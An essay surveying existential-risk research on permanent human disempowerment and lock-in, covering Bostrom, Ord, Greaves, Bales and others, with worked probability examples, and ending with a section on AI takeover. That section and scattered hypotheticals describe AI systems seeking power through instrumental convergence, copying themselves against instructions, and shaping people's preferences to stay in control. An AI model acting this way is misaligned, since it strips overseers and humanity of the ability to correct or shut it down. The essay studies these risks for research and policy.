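# Permanent loss of human control over the future: how existential-risk research frames it as a lock-in risk

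## Why a surviving humanity can still count as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, or permanently and drastically curtails it. Human extinction is the obvious example, but the definition does not require anyone to die. Some centuries from now, people could eat well and live long, healthy lives while automated systems run the economy, the armies and the governments. They could still vote and sign petitions, but their decisions would not change where civilisation is going, and they would have no realistic way to regain that influence. Some existential-risk researchers would put this outcome, called permanent disempowerment, in the same category as extinction, even though people live comfortably, because the definition is based on humanity's long-term potential.

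### Bostrom's definition and his two classifications

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. People can recover from an "endurable" disaster or find ways to cope with it, while a "terminal" one either kills them or leaves them permanently unable to live the sort of life they aspire to. The terminal category therefore includes disasters that people survive, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples include a life sentence in prison for an individual and permanent enslavement for a group. An existential risk is a terminal risk to everyone, one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable for humanity, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would be an existential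 catastrophe if it were global and permanent.

He divided existential risks into four classes. A bang is a sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a far more capable successor to present-day humanity. A shriek is a posthuman world that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation evolves slowly and irreversibly until almost nothing that people value is left.

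Loss of control appears in all four of Bostrom's categories of existential risk. The bangs include a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) that destroys humankind in pursuit of a mistaken goal. The crunches include a world government that blocks technological progress and uses surveillance or mind-control technology to make revolt impossible. The shrieks are mostly takeovers by a flawed superintelligence, by a single human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced, or by a small group that owns the first superintelligence and picks its goals. In the main whimper, evolutionary competition gradually erodes human values without anyone intending it, and Bostrom thought such a process might be impossible to halt once it had begun.

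Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) rebuilt the scheme around technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

| Class (2013) | What happens | How a loss of control could lead there |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | A takeover that leaves no intelligent life behind |
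| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable global regime blocks further technological change |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Machines or a repressive regime hold mature technology and use it badly, or competing factions waste a good start |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Conquest by a hostile outside civilisation |

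Bostrom sets subsequent ruination aside for practical purposes, because people alive today can do little about it beyond getting the earlier stages right. A surviving but powerless humanity would in most cases end up in stagnation or flawed realisation, and he considers both comparable in seriousness to extinction.

Facts alone settle whether humanity has stagnated, but whether a mature civilisation is "dismally" flawed is a value judgement, because Bostrom uses the word to mean that it achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved. This difference matters for the comfortable world described above. If machines took over and then ran a mature civilisation superbly, by whatever standard of value turns out to be correct, his definition would not count the result as a catastrophe. Loss of control can lead to several of his classes of catastrophe, but it is not a class of its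 own, and his framework does not make it bad by definition.

Bostrom also uses "humanity" in a wide sense, to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, or anything capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He does so on the grounds that membership of a biological species is not what people have reason to value, and he even suggests that permanently preventing humans from changing their own nature might be an existential catastrophe. Under his definition, machines could replace every human being without humanity going extinct. He classifies as flawed realisation one such case, a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness and so contains no one who matters morally.

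### Ord's three kinds of catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord offers a simpler scheme in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he classifies catastrophes by the kind of future that remains. Extinction leaves no humans, unrecoverable collapse leaves humans without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilisation intact but stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value. In a 2019 talk, Ord called such a dystopia "a world in chains" and gave the example of a global totalitarian regime that can perpetuate itself indefinitely.

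Ord puts most of the catastrophes that humanity survives into a single category. Bostrom classifies a world government that freezes technology as permanent stagnation, and one that perfects technology but misuses it as flawed realisation. For Ord, both can be unrecoverable dystopias, because he does not classify outcomes by how far technology advanced.

He sorts dystopias by who wants them. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, explains this division in its entry on the subject and adds examples, several from other writers.

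An *enforced* dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a fictional example, and the entry cites North Korea as arguably a real one that is stable but local. North Korea has neighbours, whereas a global dystopia would have to last with no outside world to trade with or compare itself to, so the example is only modest evidence for or against a global one lasting.

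An *undesired* dystopia can exist even though nobody wants it. In a toy case from the blogger Scott Alexander, every citizen must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. A second rule requires everyone to unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate this arrangement, but each obeys because the first to stop would die. The rules persist without a tyrant because the citizens can't coordinate to abandon them. Real societies are rarely this stark, but the same structure appears whenever each person gains by using up a shared resource that all of them would prefer to conserve.

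In a *desired* dystopia, most inhabitants are content with their world. The entry's example, from Bostrom, is a society that hands over more and more activity to digital minds that turn out to have no experiences. Its inhabitants might insist that their lives were going well, even though there would be no one to benefit.

The comfortable, powerless world could belong to any of these types, depending on how it came about and whether its people mind. If they do not mind, calling it a dystopia means overruling them, and the grounds for doing so depend on a moral theory. The EA Forum's entry notes that for a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total happiness, even a permanent world in which everyone lived like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries might be a dystopia, because it would forgo nearly all the happiness it could have had. Many people would see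 this as a reason to doubt the definition. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, accepts the underlying idea and argues that avoiding near-term catastrophe is not enough, since a civilisation that survives could still fall far short of what is possible.

### Why AI figures so prominently

Ord begins his case for worrying about AI in particular by comparing humans with other animals. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book published in the magazine Nautilus, he observes that humans can choose their future but chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot, and he attributes the difference to human mental abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. If people built an AGI that surpassed them in almost every domain, they would give up the advantage that put them in charge. They might keep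 control by some other means, most obviously alignment, which is the degree to which an AI system, or a social system such as the economy, does what people want.

Ord thought alignment would be hard because human values are too complex to write down as a formula, and in 2020 researchers were nowhere near being able to infer them in full from human behaviour. He expected near-term attempts to give a system human values to produce a flawed copy. The flaws would hardly matter in some circumstances, but he expected them to matter more as systems grew more capable. One of his illustrations is *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story about robots that look after people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do, which is close to the scenario this subject starts from. He regards even that as a relatively good case, because the builders were at least trying to serve human values.

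### Why potential, and not deaths

Neither Bostrom nor Ord defines existential catastrophe by a death toll. Bostrom explains his choice with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the surviving one per cent could rebuild, and all later history depends on them. Bostrom adds that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely show on a graph of world population over the past century.

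If Parfit is right that the main loss in extinction is the lost future, then any other event in which most of that future is lost is nearly as bad, however many people survive it. This reasoning allows a survivable outcome to count as an existential catastrophe, so anyone who rejects Parfit's judgement about extinction needs another reason to count it as one.

The amount of future life that could be lost depends on one's assumptions. In his most cautious estimate, Bostrom assumes that Earth supports a billion people for another billion years, which gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. If humans settle other star systems, and one star in a thousand has a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years, he gets at least 10³⁴ years of life. Including minds that run on computers raises the figure to 10⁵⁴. He concedes that several inputs are debatable, but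 says the totals would still be astronomical if those inputs changed by a few orders of magnitude. From these totals he derives a rule of thumb, maxipok, which tells altruists to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

The totals describe what physics might allow. Estimating the loss from a catastrophe also requires estimating how likely humanity was to use that opportunity, and how well. Disempowerment is harder still to assess, because a civilisation outside human control might still contain 10¹⁶ people, or far more, so we can't infer a loss from population alone. The loss would have to lie in how well those people live, or in what they could have become.

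Bostrom's calculation also makes moral assumptions. It assumes that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up across people, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Anyone who accepts all this can easily reach longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, but many philosophers do not accept it. On some "person-affecting" views, which tie the value of an outcome to how it affects particular people, it is unclear that preventing future people from ever existing is a great loss. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that those who deny that extinction would be enormously bad are still likely to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. An oppressive future is bad for the people who live in it, which supports counting a world in chains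 as a catastrophe but gives less support to counting a world where people are powerless and content as one.

Other reasons for protecting humanity's potential do not rely on adding up lives. Ord's include what the present generation owes to the ones that built its inheritance, and the possibility that only humans can shape the future towards what is good or just. Bostrom's argument from ignorance seems the most relevant to control. He suggests that people may be badly confused about what is valuable and may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, it is very valuable to keep the ability to learn what matters and to steer accordingly. A humanity that had permanently lost its influence could not act on anything it learned later, however pleasant its circumstances. But the argument assumes that humans would use their influence to correct mistakes at least as well as whoever or whatever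 replaced them.

### What "potential" means

Greaves shows why humanity's potential should not be defined as the value of the best future that is still possible. She imagines a global dictatorship that advanced technology makes almost impossible to remove, but which has about a one per cent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before, since the regime might fall, yet it would be odd to deny that a catastrophe had happened. She also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best available course of action, but objects that many of the feared outcomes are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow it.

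Her preferred reading is expected value: the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

where E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stood before, E_C(V) is its expected value supposing that C happens, and E_X(V) is its expected value supposing that humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. The fraction α sets how large the loss must be. Greaves suggests that 90 per cent would do, and that 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

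To see how this applies to the dictatorship, suppose that immediate extinction is worth 0, humanity's prospects before the takeover were worth 100, life under the regime is worth 2, and an overthrow would restore the full 100. These numbers are invented. With a one per cent chance of overthrow, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or just under 3. The loss is about 97 per cent as large as the loss from extinction, which meets even the stricter threshold. If the comfortable, powerless world is worth 60 instead of 2, its loss meets neither threshold. The classification therefore depends heavily on the value assigned to the surviving world, which nobody knows how to measure.

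Greaves's definition also distinguishes losing potential from discovering the loss. In her "secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement forms, with good reason to hope for success. Only the regime's inner circle knows that its AI technology has made its rule permanent. In her view, the catastrophe happens at the takeover. If the resistance later discovered the truth, it would learn that its prospects had always been hopeless, but the discovery would not make them worse.

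## What it means to lose control for good

The resistance movement in Greaves's secret lock-in case has lost control to the people who run the dictatorship, one of whom could still change its course. Researchers also speak of humanity losing control when no human makes the decisions that matter, in which case the dictator has lost control too. To judge a loss of control, we need to know who had control, what they controlled, and how long they will be without it.

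### Whose control, and over what

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to make other people do things they would not otherwise do, and power-to is the ability to do a wide range of things oneself. He uses this distinction to describe three ways powerful AI systems could disempower humans.

*Domination* is his term for illegitimate power-over. The word "illegitimate" matters because some power-over is harmless. A good basketball coach, for example, decides who trains and who plays, but the players agree to this and benefit from it. *Incapacitation* is a loss of power-to, in particular the power to get food and shelter, form relationships and build a life worth living. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of whatever influence humans, as a species, would otherwise have had over the decisions that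 shape civilisation.

Disenfranchisement in this sense requires much more than the end of democracy. Under a world dictator, billions of people lose the vote, but a human still decides where civilisation goes. Bales applies the term only where AI systems have displaced every process in which humans play a central part, whether a global election or the whims of one man. People can lose control as individuals, as citizens or as a species, and one loss need not bring the others. Poverty can leave someone in a healthy democracy with little control over their own life. In the comfortable, powerless world described earlier, people run their own lives as they please but humanity has no say in where civilisation goes, so they are disenfranchised without being incapacitated.

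It is less clear whether they are also dominated. On a view associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, a person is dominated if someone else *could* interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. Bales thinks this kind of domination would follow fairly easily once capable AI systems ran the economy and the armed forces, so he focuses on power that the systems actually use.

Bales also describes a case in which humans keep nearly everything they have today. They control most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humans remain free on Earth but have no part in most of what happens in the galaxy. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this is disempowerment, because the answer partly depends on whether the outcome is undesirable. I think he is right that the meaning of the word alone isn't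 enough to decide this. The loss is enormous if humanity's potential is measured in star systems, but someone who cares mainly about present people and their descendants on Earth may see none.

The definition is harder to apply when people keep all their formal powers, so that voters still choose the government and it still obeys them, but AI systems have formed the beliefs and preferences behind their votes. Bales does not class this as disenfranchisement, though he says it raises similar problems.

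None of these losses follows simply from AI systems becoming more capable. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other must lose, but one party can gain power-to, the ability to achieve its own goals, without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and can do more of what she wants, and her patients can do more of what they want too. Anyone who argues that powerful AI would disempower humans has to explain why the systems would gain power at human expense, for example by taking resources that people need.

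### Losing control of a system and losing control of the future

AI developers and regulators often use "loss of control" to mean something much smaller. Suppose a company's AI agent copies itself onto rented servers against its instructions, and engineers find and delete the copies a week later. The company has lost control of one system for one week. This local loss of control has almost no effect on who steers civilisation.

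The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models defines loss of control without requiring it to last. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the wording, which describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control more strictly, as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It distinguishes these scenarios from present-day cases of AI systems behaving in ways their developers or users did not intend.

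The report's wording has changed since the previous edition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still does. There may be no clear path only because nobody has found one yet, and somebody may find one next year. The report's 2026 wording covers a different situation, in which everyone knows how to regain control (by shutting down most of the world's computers, say) but doing so would be ruinous. Recovery is still possible in that situation, so a loss of control in the report's sense need not be permanent.

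A permanent loss of control also need not involve all of humanity. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that an irreversible loss of control of some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". For example, a self-copying program that nobody can fully remove from the internet might be a nuisance for centuries without changing who runs the world.

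Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, try to put such cases on a scale. They took 12 scenarios from the literature and placed each by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). From this they derive three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
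- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent, with human extinction as the example.

This is useful for emergency planners, but the team excluded human disempowerment, the outcome that matters most here, as too uncertain. The team also used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence. That proxy would work badly for a rich world in which humans had no influence, because the economy might be growing faster than ever.

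People could also be disempowered without losing control of any particular AI system. In a footnote, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. In a passive case, every system might do what its operator asks. A company could switch off any one of its AI managers, but doing so would bankrupt it, and every other company would be in the same position. Local loss of control is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for permanent disempowerment.

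*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of influence and of any realistic means of restoring it. This definition fits both routes. Handing decisions to machines alone does not meet it, since people may still be able to overrule the machines, replace them or revise the arrangement.

Much depends on what counts as "realistic". A parliament might keep the legal right to switch off the AI systems that run its country's power grid and food supply, but it would have no realistic option of doing so if millions of people would die that winter as a result. A working manual backup would make the option realistic. Sienicki and Sienicki do not offer a threshold, and I doubt there is a sharp one.

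### Does anyone control the future now?

One can object that humanity can't lose control of the future because it has never had it. No person or committee chose the Industrial Revolution. Governments build weapons that they would all prefer not to need, and the climate is warming although hardly anyone wants it to. History looks mostly like the combined result of billions of people pursuing their own ends, and most of those people have had very little power.

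I think this is correct as a description, and it is a good reason not to talk as if humanity were about to give up unified control of its future. But the definitions above mostly concern influence, which people can have even when no single person or group is in control. Rulers need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and firms need workers and customers. These people can refuse, complain, strike, vote or leave, which limits how far a society can move against them.

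People can also correct mistakes. In 1987, after scientists had found that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase those chemicals down. This required some people to notice the damage, others to be able to act on it, and their action to make a difference, but it didn't require anyone to control civilisation. If humanity were permanently disempowered, people might still notice a problem and even agree on what to do, but their agreement would change nothing.

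Bales avoids the problem with a comparative definition. Humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that it lacks the influence it would otherwise have had, so the definition can apply even if that influence would have been modest. The objection still partly holds, because people lose less if they would have had little influence anyway. Anyone who thinks human civilisation corrects its mistakes only rarely and by luck should therefore consider disempowerment a smaller loss. Part of the answer is that people who keep their influence can also build better ways of using it.

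Control over the future differs from openness. If a lottery picked the course of civilisation each century, the future would be open, but nobody would control it. If a wise population thought hard about what it wanted and then stuck to its decision, people would be in full control even though an outsider could predict the future well. The distinction matters because the standard accounts of lock-in don't all measure the same thing.

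### Four accounts of lock-in

Ord's definition in *The Precipice* is the most intuitive: lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". But the definition doesn't specify who must be unable to change them. Under a dictatorship, the subjects may have no way to alter a law that the dictator can change easily. AI makes the definition even harder to apply. If engineers build a system that will never be motivated to change its goals, but that has the technical means to rewrite them, it is hard to say whether change is possible for it.

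A second account, in the physicist Jess Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021), ties lock-in to an AGI that can make its own goals permanent. Under the definition that comes out of his work, values are locked in when an AGI singleton holds them stably. A singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top. The lock-in is global if it covers all life originating on Earth. This definition is precise and fairly easy to apply, but it is too narrow for general use because it leaves out extinction, a stable balance between several powers, and an automated economy that no one directs.

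*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty about it before that time and much less afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. This definition leaves out both the singleton and the question of who can change what. Human extinction meets it, and so does the departure of many independent groups of space settlers in different directions, if that makes global coordination permanently impossible.

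*Value lock-in* is a special case of lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values outside it. To be of interest, the lock-in should last for at least millions of years, though it need not last until the end of civilisation.

The definition depends on uncertainty, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the uncertainty of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations similar to ours but still can't predict things like the weather or the genes of people not yet born. If they used an ignorant person's uncertainty, lock-in would depend on how little that person knew. In Greaves's case of a secret dictatorship, the resistance is still uncertain whether the regime will fall, but the informed observer is not, so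 the lock-in has already happened.

They admit that treating a future as locked in once it becomes predictable has a weakness. Suppose that a government hastily fixes its current opinions into law for all time, while another society reflects for centuries, settles on its values, and remains willing to reconsider them, although it probably never will. Both futures are predictable, so both count as locked in, but most people would say that only the first society has given something up.

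MacAskill prefers to avoid the term "lock-in". His essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, answers critics who say that the effects of our actions on the distant future fade over time, with extinction as the only exception. His reply requires effects that meet three conditions: they could easily have failed to occur, they are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably change the expected value of the future.

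He explains why he doesn't use the more obvious definitions of lock-in. Defining it as a state that nobody can escape would leave out rulers who could change society but never will, which he regards as some of the central cases. If it is defined as a state that persists, whether a society counts as locked in depends on how loosely one describes its state. A society in an endless cycle of booms and busts keeps changing, but it is still stuck. In another of his examples, either the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the invention of superintelligence. The system of government might then change many times, but which country had won could still matter a great deal in the very long run.

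MacAskill regards the uncertainty-based definition as the best available account of lock-in, but thinks it amounts to a large amount of predictable path-dependence. There is no agreed threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction in it, so lock-in has no sharp boundary. A drawback of his own concept is that applying it requires judging whether an event makes the future better or worse in expectation, which takes both a forecast and a view about what is valuable. It also excludes anything that was going to happen regardless. If every possible history ended in human disempowerment, then disempowerment would be permanent and perhaps terrible, but not path-dependent.

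### How long is "for good"?

Nothing in politics is literally impossible to reverse, so it helps to work with chances. Let h be the probability that an arrangement ends in any given year. If h stays constant, and each year is independent of the others, the probability that the arrangement lasts T years is

P(lasts T years) = (1 − h)^T.

An arrangement with a constant chance h of ending each year lasts 1/h years on average. If that chance is 1 in 250, the average is 250 years, which is very durable by historical standards, but the arrangement has only about a 2 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

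| Yearly chance of reversal | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 1 million years | Lasts 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 | 2% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | over 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |

Whether something is permanent therefore depends on the period one cares about. A regime with a 1 in 100 million chance of ending each year will almost certainly last a million years, more than three times as long as our species has existed. But it would last about 100 million years on average, which is a tenth of the billion years on Earth that Bostrom assumed in his cautious estimate of the human future.

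As a result, such a regime may not meet the definition of an existential catastrophe. Suppose that the regime is worth nothing while it lasts, that humanity recovers completely when it ends, and that each of the billion years is worth the same. The expected loss is then about 10 per cent of the future's value, well short of even the 50 per cent threshold that Greaves called reasonable. To reach 50 per cent on these assumptions, the yearly chance of reversal would have to be below about 1 in 630 million. But assuming complete recovery may understate the loss, since a regime that lasted 100 million years might use up resources or kill off the people who could have replaced it.

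We also don't know h, the chance that an institution ends in a given year, and averaging its possible values can mislead us. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a new world government has a 1 in 250 chance of ending each year or a 1 in 100 million chance. The average of the two rates is about 1 in 500, and at that rate the government would have practically no chance of surviving a million years. The correct calculation averages the survival probabilities instead, and gives about 50 per cent. This is why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that an institution may be "50% likely to be very stable", which is different from saying that it has an even chance of falling soon. For very long periods, nearly all of the probability of survival comes from the hypotheses in which the institution is extremely stable, so we should look for reassurance in evidence against those hypotheses.

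The assumption of a constant h is the one most likely to fail, because a regime can use the time it has to secure more. In MacAskill's Forethought essay, a world government confident of holding power for 10 years uses them to secure another 20, then uses those to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A steady rate is still a fair first approximation, because historically, shocks such as invasions and succession crises have kept arriving.

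A government's chance of lasting depends heavily on how fast its risk of losing power falls, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, and each period is twice as long as the last, starting with 10 years. It then has about a 17 per cent chance of surviving the 17 periods needed to pass a million years. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent *per decade*, that chance would be practically zero. If the risk in each period also halves, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. The example doesn't establish whether or how a real government could reduce its risk like this, for instance through loyal AI systems.

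There may be no single moment at which control is lost. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a group could begin with modest measures to keep society stable for a few decades, add to them as its technology and confidence improved, and end up with highly stable values without ever having decided to lock them in. The last good chance to stop this process might come long before anyone could show that it was irreversible.

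### Is a permanent state bound to arrive?

The same arithmetic supports an argument that lock-in of some kind is nearly inevitable. If there is a fixed probability p each year that society enters a state it will never leave, then the probability that it has done so after T years is

P(entered by year T) = 1 − (1 − p)^T.

If society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of stabilising some of its features, the chance that it will have done so is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and over 99 per cent after 5,000. Civilisation could last far longer than that, so even a small yearly chance seems to be enough to make this likely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this a solid reason to expect that it will eventually happen.

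The argument fails if p, the annual chance of entering a permanent state, falls fast enough. Suppose p starts at 0.1 per cent and falls by one per cent of its value every year, because each generation gets slightly better at preventing irreversible mistakes. The total chance of entering a permanent state is then only about 10 per cent, however long civilisation lasts. *AGI and Lock-in* replies that many permanent states do not seem too unlikely today, so if they became permanently very unlikely, something important about society would already have stabilised. I find that convincing, but it makes the conclusion much weaker. A world that had reliably ruled out tyranny and extinction but left everything else open would be "locked in" in this minimal sense, and almost nobody would object to it.

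The argument about waiting long enough also works only if the permanent states really are permanent. If society enters a stable state with probability p each year and leaves it with probability h each year, then in the long run it spends a fraction p/(p + h) of its time there. With p at 0.1 per cent and h at 1 in 250, that is 20 per cent, so society would keep moving in and out of long-lived regimes, as it arguably has so far. With h at 1 in 100 million, it is 99.999 per cent. The argument therefore depends on the claim that some future arrangement could have a tiny h, which it can't itself establish.

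Even if the argument is sound, we cannot infer from it which permanent state to expect, because extinction, a tyranny and a durable, decent constitution would all fit its conclusion.

### Five cases

The four accounts of lock-in can give different verdicts on the same future, and none of them matches permanent disempowerment exactly. To see this, compare five futures:

- *Extinction.* A disaster kills every human being this century.
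- *World dictator.* One man holds uncontested power over the world. He may change his mind or even step down, and no AI system is committed to preserving his values.
- *Market drift.* Automated firms and governments compete, and their competition keeps transforming the world. Nobody directs it, and humans can no longer affect it.
- *Democratic constitution.* A single AGI enforces a constitution that guarantees free elections worldwide. Voters can adopt any policy that it permits, but no one can ever amend it.
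- *AI guardian.* A single AGI with stable values runs the world as it sees fit. One of its values is to give power back if humans ask for it.

| Case | Almost impossible to change? | AGI singleton with stable values? | Sharp fall in uncertainty? | Persistent path-dependence? | Permanent disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No, since no humans remain |
| World dictator | For his subjects, not for him | No | Only if his choices are predictable | Yes | Not of the species |
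| Market drift | Yes | No | About human powerlessness, yes; about the rest, perhaps not | Only if it was avoidable and changes expected value | Yes |
| Democratic constitution | The constitution, yes; policy, no | Yes | About the constitution, yes; about policy, no | Yes, if it changes expected value | No |
| AI guardian | No | Yes | Depends on how likely people are to ask | Depends on how likely people are to ask | No, if asking would work |

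Even extinction is a less clear-cut case than it looks, on MacAskill's account. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals did not, and he puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe at around half. Extinction would still be persistent and path-dependent, but part of its effect would be to change who lives here rather than whether anyone does.

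The accounts disagree about the dictator because he is unpredictable. For MacAskill, his rise would clearly be a persistently path-dependent event. Someone who wins that much power will probably want to keep it and will rarely have to listen to anyone who disagrees with him, so his rise changes the odds on the whole future even though he might still step down. The informed observer in *AGI and Lock-in* might not see a lock-in until he begins to entrench himself, because the range of possible futures could stay wide until then. Defining the risk as control passing from humanity to machines excludes the dictator, since a human is still in control, even though he has taken control from almost everyone alive. By Greaves's test, however, his rise could easily be an existential catastrophe.

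Market drift is the clearest case of permanent disempowerment in the table, but the singleton account doesn't cover it at all. The uncertainty account covers it only if we choose the right feature of the future. What the economy will produce in 10,000 years may be as uncertain as ever, even if it is certain that humans will have no say in it. Because the definition works for any feature that someone thinks important, two people can apply it correctly to the same world and disagree about whether lock-in has occurred.

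The constitution shows why lock-in should be distinguished from loss of control. Voters' influence over policy is more secure than it has ever been, because no general or demagogue can take it from them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. But later generations have lost some control to the one that wrote the constitution. That generation has shaped the future more than any before it, and its descendants can't undo what it wrote. If the founders left out a right that people later come to see as essential, or gave the vote to the wrong set of beings, voters won't be able to fix the mistake even when they recognise it.

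On the singleton account, the guardian's values are locked in from the first day because they never change, including the one that tells it to give up power when asked. On Ord's account, the arrangement is not locked in, because humans can change it by asking. Oddly, on the uncertainty account, the future would also become more predictable in one respect if people were certain to ask for power back next year. Whether humans are permanently disempowered depends on whether they could really take power back. They would have to know that they could ask, be able to agree on asking, and still be capable of running things if the guardian said yes. They would also have to be able to want power back. A guardian that shaped their preferences so that they never did could stay in control indefinitely without breaking its promise.

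## Sudden loss: takeover by AI systems or by a small group

The world dictator and the AI guardian in those five cases rule the world from the start. Nobody has ever ruled the world, so anyone worried about such rulers has to explain how one could come to power. Researchers mostly describe two sudden routes. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power over humanity against its will. In an AI-enabled coup, a few people use AI systems to gain power over everyone else.

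### From a small lead to a singleton

The best-known account of AI takeover is in *Superintelligence* (2014), where Bostrom compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, much as Ord does with chimpanzees. But humans act first, because they design the machine and choose its starting conditions.

Bostrom's argument begins with a fast gain in capability. He treats the speed of improvement as a ratio:

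rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As long as human researchers supply most of the effort, it grows slowly. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so every improvement also speeds up the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, growth can slow or stop. The formula doesn't determine which would happen.

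Fast growth in AI capability matters because it widens the leading project's advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that two projects follow the same path six months apart. The leader is about 19 per cent ahead if capability doubles every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a technological or other lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. He thought that reaching strong superintelligence a few months before anyone else might be enough, and that the leading project could gain such an advantage even if progress was not especially fast.

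A group that has the advantage may not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world with them. People in that position may fear the consequences, disagree among themselves or think conquest wrong. Bostrom argued that an AI system might have fewer reasons to hold back. It could stop rival systems from ever catching up, which would make it a singleton, and then pursue whatever goals it had.

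The step from intelligence to domination is the weakest part of this scenario. A system that can outthink every human still needs computers, energy and factories, and it may have to wait months for the result of a physical experiment. Rivals may also copy its advances before its lead becomes decisive.

### Why many different goals would favour power

Bostrom's three steps don't explain why a machine would try to dominate anyone. The usual explanation is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to want many of the same means. Money, computing power and better technology help with almost any goal, and so does continuing to exist. This explanation doesn't assume that the machine would be hostile or ambitious. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a careful version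 of it, building on Bostrom and on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro.

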